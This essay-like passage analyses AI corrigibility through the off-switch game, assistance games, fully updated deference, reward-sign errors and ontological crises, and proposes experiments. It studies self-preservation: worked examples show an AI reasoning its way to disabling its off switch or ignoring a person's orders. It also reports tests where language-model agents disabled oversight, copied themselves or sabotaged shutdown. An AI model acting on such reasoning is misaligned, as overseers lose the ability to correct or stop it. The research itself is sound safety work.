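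The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* discusses the complaint that safety researchers would worry whether or not an AI defended its values, since one that doesn't is easy to turn evil. The complaint has some force, but developers can use ordinary security to control who may change an AI's objective. An AI that resists everyone would also resist people who have found an error in its objective.

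A capable system would not necessarily resist correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that an agent may have many goals, and that respect for human preferences could be one of them. The same point applies to corrections. If the assistant also valued its developers' consent at 20 units, it would accept a correction that lost 17.6. Predicting resistance therefore requires assumptions about what the system values and how much. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to convert goals into versions that lead a system to accept interruption, provided the original goal places no value on its own survival.

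### Learning under a fixed goal

A system that learns what people want might seem to change its objective constantly. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes two ways to picture this learning. The system can be a series of agents, each of which uses new information to determine the values of the next, or a single agent that updates a probability distribution over values.

The series of agents shows the danger more clearly, because each agent has a reason to influence what its successor learns. An assistant that currently favours abstaining could ask the smoker's opinion on Sunday evening, when the smoker will say "abstain", and avoid asking on Monday morning. It could also stop learning altogether. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

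Assistance games avoid this because the machine's goal is always to do what the person prefers, and only its beliefs about those preferences change. Evidence about them therefore helps the machine reach its goal. This does not settle whether the machine would also let the person stop it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain how much an action is worth to them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to the person.

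Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for that person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

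Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the limit falls to 0.05. In both cases, the robot should wait only if the person errs less often than the robot would by following its own best guess. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake.

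Sometimes an AI system should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because too little confidence will make it ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

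### How the bias model decides whether the system listens

The robot calculates e from its bias model. With 10 units at stake, e is 0.27 under the Boltzmann formula if β is 0.1. A robot that assumes this β will wait when it is 60% sure of its plan and go ahead when it is 95% sure. If the developer sets β at 1, e is below 0.0001 and the robot will nearly always wait. But it will also take the person's mistakes for preferences, as it would with the smoker's cigarettes.

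Systematic biases create a harder problem. Suppose the smoker asks an assistant on Sunday to lock the cigarettes away, then on Monday morning orders it to unlock them. The assistant assigns a 60% probability to keeping them locked being worth +10, and 40% to it being worth −10. Its bias model predicts that someone who wants to quit will give this order 90% of the time, and that someone who doesn't will always give it. Obeying the smoker's decision is worth only 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6, compared with 2 for keeping the cigarettes locked whatever the smoker decides. The bias model that helps the assistant recognise that the smoker wants to quit also gives it a reason to ignore the smoker's orders.

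This may be exactly what the smoker asked for, but an AI can use the same reasoning to dismiss a justified protest. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay by Freedman and Gleave, examines how easily deference breaks down in assistance games. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games, and a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.) In a comment on the essay, Gleave imagines an AI convinced that somebody loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the AI might decide that they are biased against admitting to such a plain taste.

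The essay also finds that deference can fail when the game lasts for many rounds, even if the person is rational. Suppose a robot proposes an action worth −1 in the first of 100 rounds, and the person tells it to switch off. Another action might be worth +1 in each of the remaining rounds, so the robot has a reason to stay on and propose it. A "wait" button solves this by letting the person reject a single proposal without ending the game. A command to switch off then means that nothing else is worth trying. Constant questions would also be tiresome, since few people want a household robot that checks with them before it picks up each mug.

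### Deference after the system has learned

So far, the robot has learned about the action only from the person's decision, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot could instead disable its switch, read the person's diary to learn for certain what the action is worth, and then decide. This plan is worth 6, while waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5.

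Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. People might tell an AI that is uncertain about its goal that it should let them switch it off, because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. The AI would do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it has to keep running to learn.

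If the AI's conclusions are correct, stopping it would be a mistake, so its refusal to stop does no harm. The objection matters when learning leads the AI to the wrong conclusion. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Alexander illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so it asks, hears "red", and makes red paperclips.

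Suppose an assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the smoker likes smoking and a 20% chance that they smoke out of temptation. It could get stuck in a similar way if the smoker's answers, like the smoking itself, fit both explanations. If smoking is better by 1 unit in the first case and worse by 1 in the second, it is better by 0.6 units on average. Yudkowsky argues that once an AI expects no more useful evidence, it will treat such an average as a fixed objective. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this worry more serious, because it implies that behaviour alone can't settle some of these questions.

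In an exchange that Alexander published with the essay, Stuart Russell replied that the paperclip AI would have to start by giving zero probability to every goal except coloured paperclips, which would be a fault in that AI's design rather than in deference. An AI with reasonable starting beliefs would act cautiously and ask permission. Even if its final objective were slightly wrong, so that people got only 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than without its help.

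Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it isn't certain. He thinks every learning rule anyone can currently state would end far from human values. Alexander concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

Russell is right that a broad set of starting beliefs would prevent the paperclip case. But the 99.9% figure describes the outcome, and developers control only the assumptions. Skalse and Abate's work on discount factors shows that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly perfect result.

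### When the starting assumptions are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out what happens when the system's reward function contains an error. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the rest, and the person knows which case applies. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system read −50 as +54. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the person advises, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Even if the person always gives the best advice, the average result is

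0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

so people would be better off without the system.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty system calculates an expected value of 54 for carrying on. The earlier theorems don't apply, since they assume the system draws the right conclusions from its evidence. Carey notes that wrong starting probabilities can cause the same failure. A sign error is more plausible than it may sound, because a system that applies the Boltzmann formula to the smoker makes one in effect, valuing smoking at +2.2 when the true figure is −1.

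If programmers force the system to obey a shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and switch the system off if it disobeys. This raises the average result to 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Developers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then it would shut down even when working properly. They could instead give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts. Carey concluded that developers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately, and that the system has some reason to keep even when its other assumptions are wrong.

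Gleave replies that any method can fail if developers implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. Developers can make assistance games less fragile by including many different models of human behaviour from the start. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a separate part of the utility function that always takes priority over the task. The system's willingness to stop then does not depend on how uncertain it is about people's preferences, which addresses the problem more directly than adding uncertainty does.

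Christiano replies, more optimistically, that a system with only a rough model of its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would like that model to improve. It should therefore help with corrections and become easier to correct over time. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen argues that this process fixes only the faults that developers can find. He compares it to testing a cargo ship on a lake, which reveals leaks but not the effects of a storm after ten years at sea.

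A bias model could have this kind of fault. An assistant might accept every correction about coffee and office supplies, yet treat any criticism of its model of temptation as a product of the smoker's temptation. Its developers would see a long record of cooperation, but might never have tested whether it accepts corrections to its model of temptation, which is the important case.

### When a better theory replaces the old one

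An objective describes outcomes in terms of an ontology, which is a model of what exists. A system that learns may find a better ontology and adopt it. If its objective is no longer well defined in the new ontology, the system has an *ontological crisis*. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem.

Suppose a nineteenth-century town tells a system to minimise miasma, the foul air that many doctors blamed for disease. The system then learns that germs cause the diseases and that miasma doesn't exist. It could decide that its work is finished, keep removing bad smells, or start cleaning the water. Most people would choose to clean the water because they know why the town worried about miasma, but the objective didn't include that reason.

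Omohundro's argument doesn't help here. An agent can judge a proposed new goal by its present goal, but after this discovery it can no longer use its present goal to determine which outcomes are better.

De Blanc proposed translating the objective automatically, by matching the states in the new model to those in the old one so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In a test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The method matched the ends of the two corridors, and matched the new middle position about equally to the old second and third ones, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. But if it had wanted to stand in the second of the original four positions, the translation would have given the new middle position about half the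 full value, although nobody had chosen that value.

De Blanc considered the method makeshift and expected it to need too much computation for large models. A developer could avoid the problem by defining the objective in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when its theories change. But the agent would then have a reason to manipulate the signal.

Bias models are especially vulnerable to an ontological crisis because a better theory of the mind might drop their central terms. Infante and colleagues already doubt that an inner rational agent exists. A system with a very good theory of the brain might predict everything the smoker does without using anything that corresponds to "preference" or "temptation". If several brain processes matched the old idea of preference equally well, the system itself would have to make a normative assumption to choose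 between them.

### Testing real systems

These arguments concern idealised agents, and it is unclear how well they describe trained language models. *SurvAIval* (2026) recounts tests in which some language-model agents disabled oversight, copied themselves or sabotaged a shutdown script. Thorstad cautions that this behaviour doesn't show that a model is protecting its values, because it may simply be trying to finish the task people gave it.

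Researchers could test this more directly by training assistants on a preference model with a deliberate error, such as a missing temptation term. They would then tell each assistant that it is about to be changed and give it a chance to interfere. Some assistants would hear that the change corrects the error, others that it makes the preference model worse, and others that it only makes them run faster. An assistant that resists any interruption would interfere in all three cases. One that protects its objective would resist both changes to the preference model but accept the extra speed. One that tries to serve the person's real preferences would resist at most the harmful change.

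The researchers could also vary how sure an assistant is of its plan and how often it expects the person to be wrong. If it stopped deferring near the limits in the off-switch game, its bias model would be controlling whether it defers. They should then correct the bias model, for example by giving the assistant good evidence that the person's protests are sincere, and see whether it starts to defer. To test ontological crises, they could teach the assistant a fictional science that drops a term used in the assistant's instructions, and check whether it asks what people had wanted.

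A weak system may accept corrections only because it can't resist them, and a more capable one may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiments as systems became more capable, in situations unlike those used in training. If each generation accepted corrections more reliably in unfamiliar situations, that would support Christiano's view. If systems accepted them only in situations like those in training, Gillen's comparison with the ship would look more accurate.
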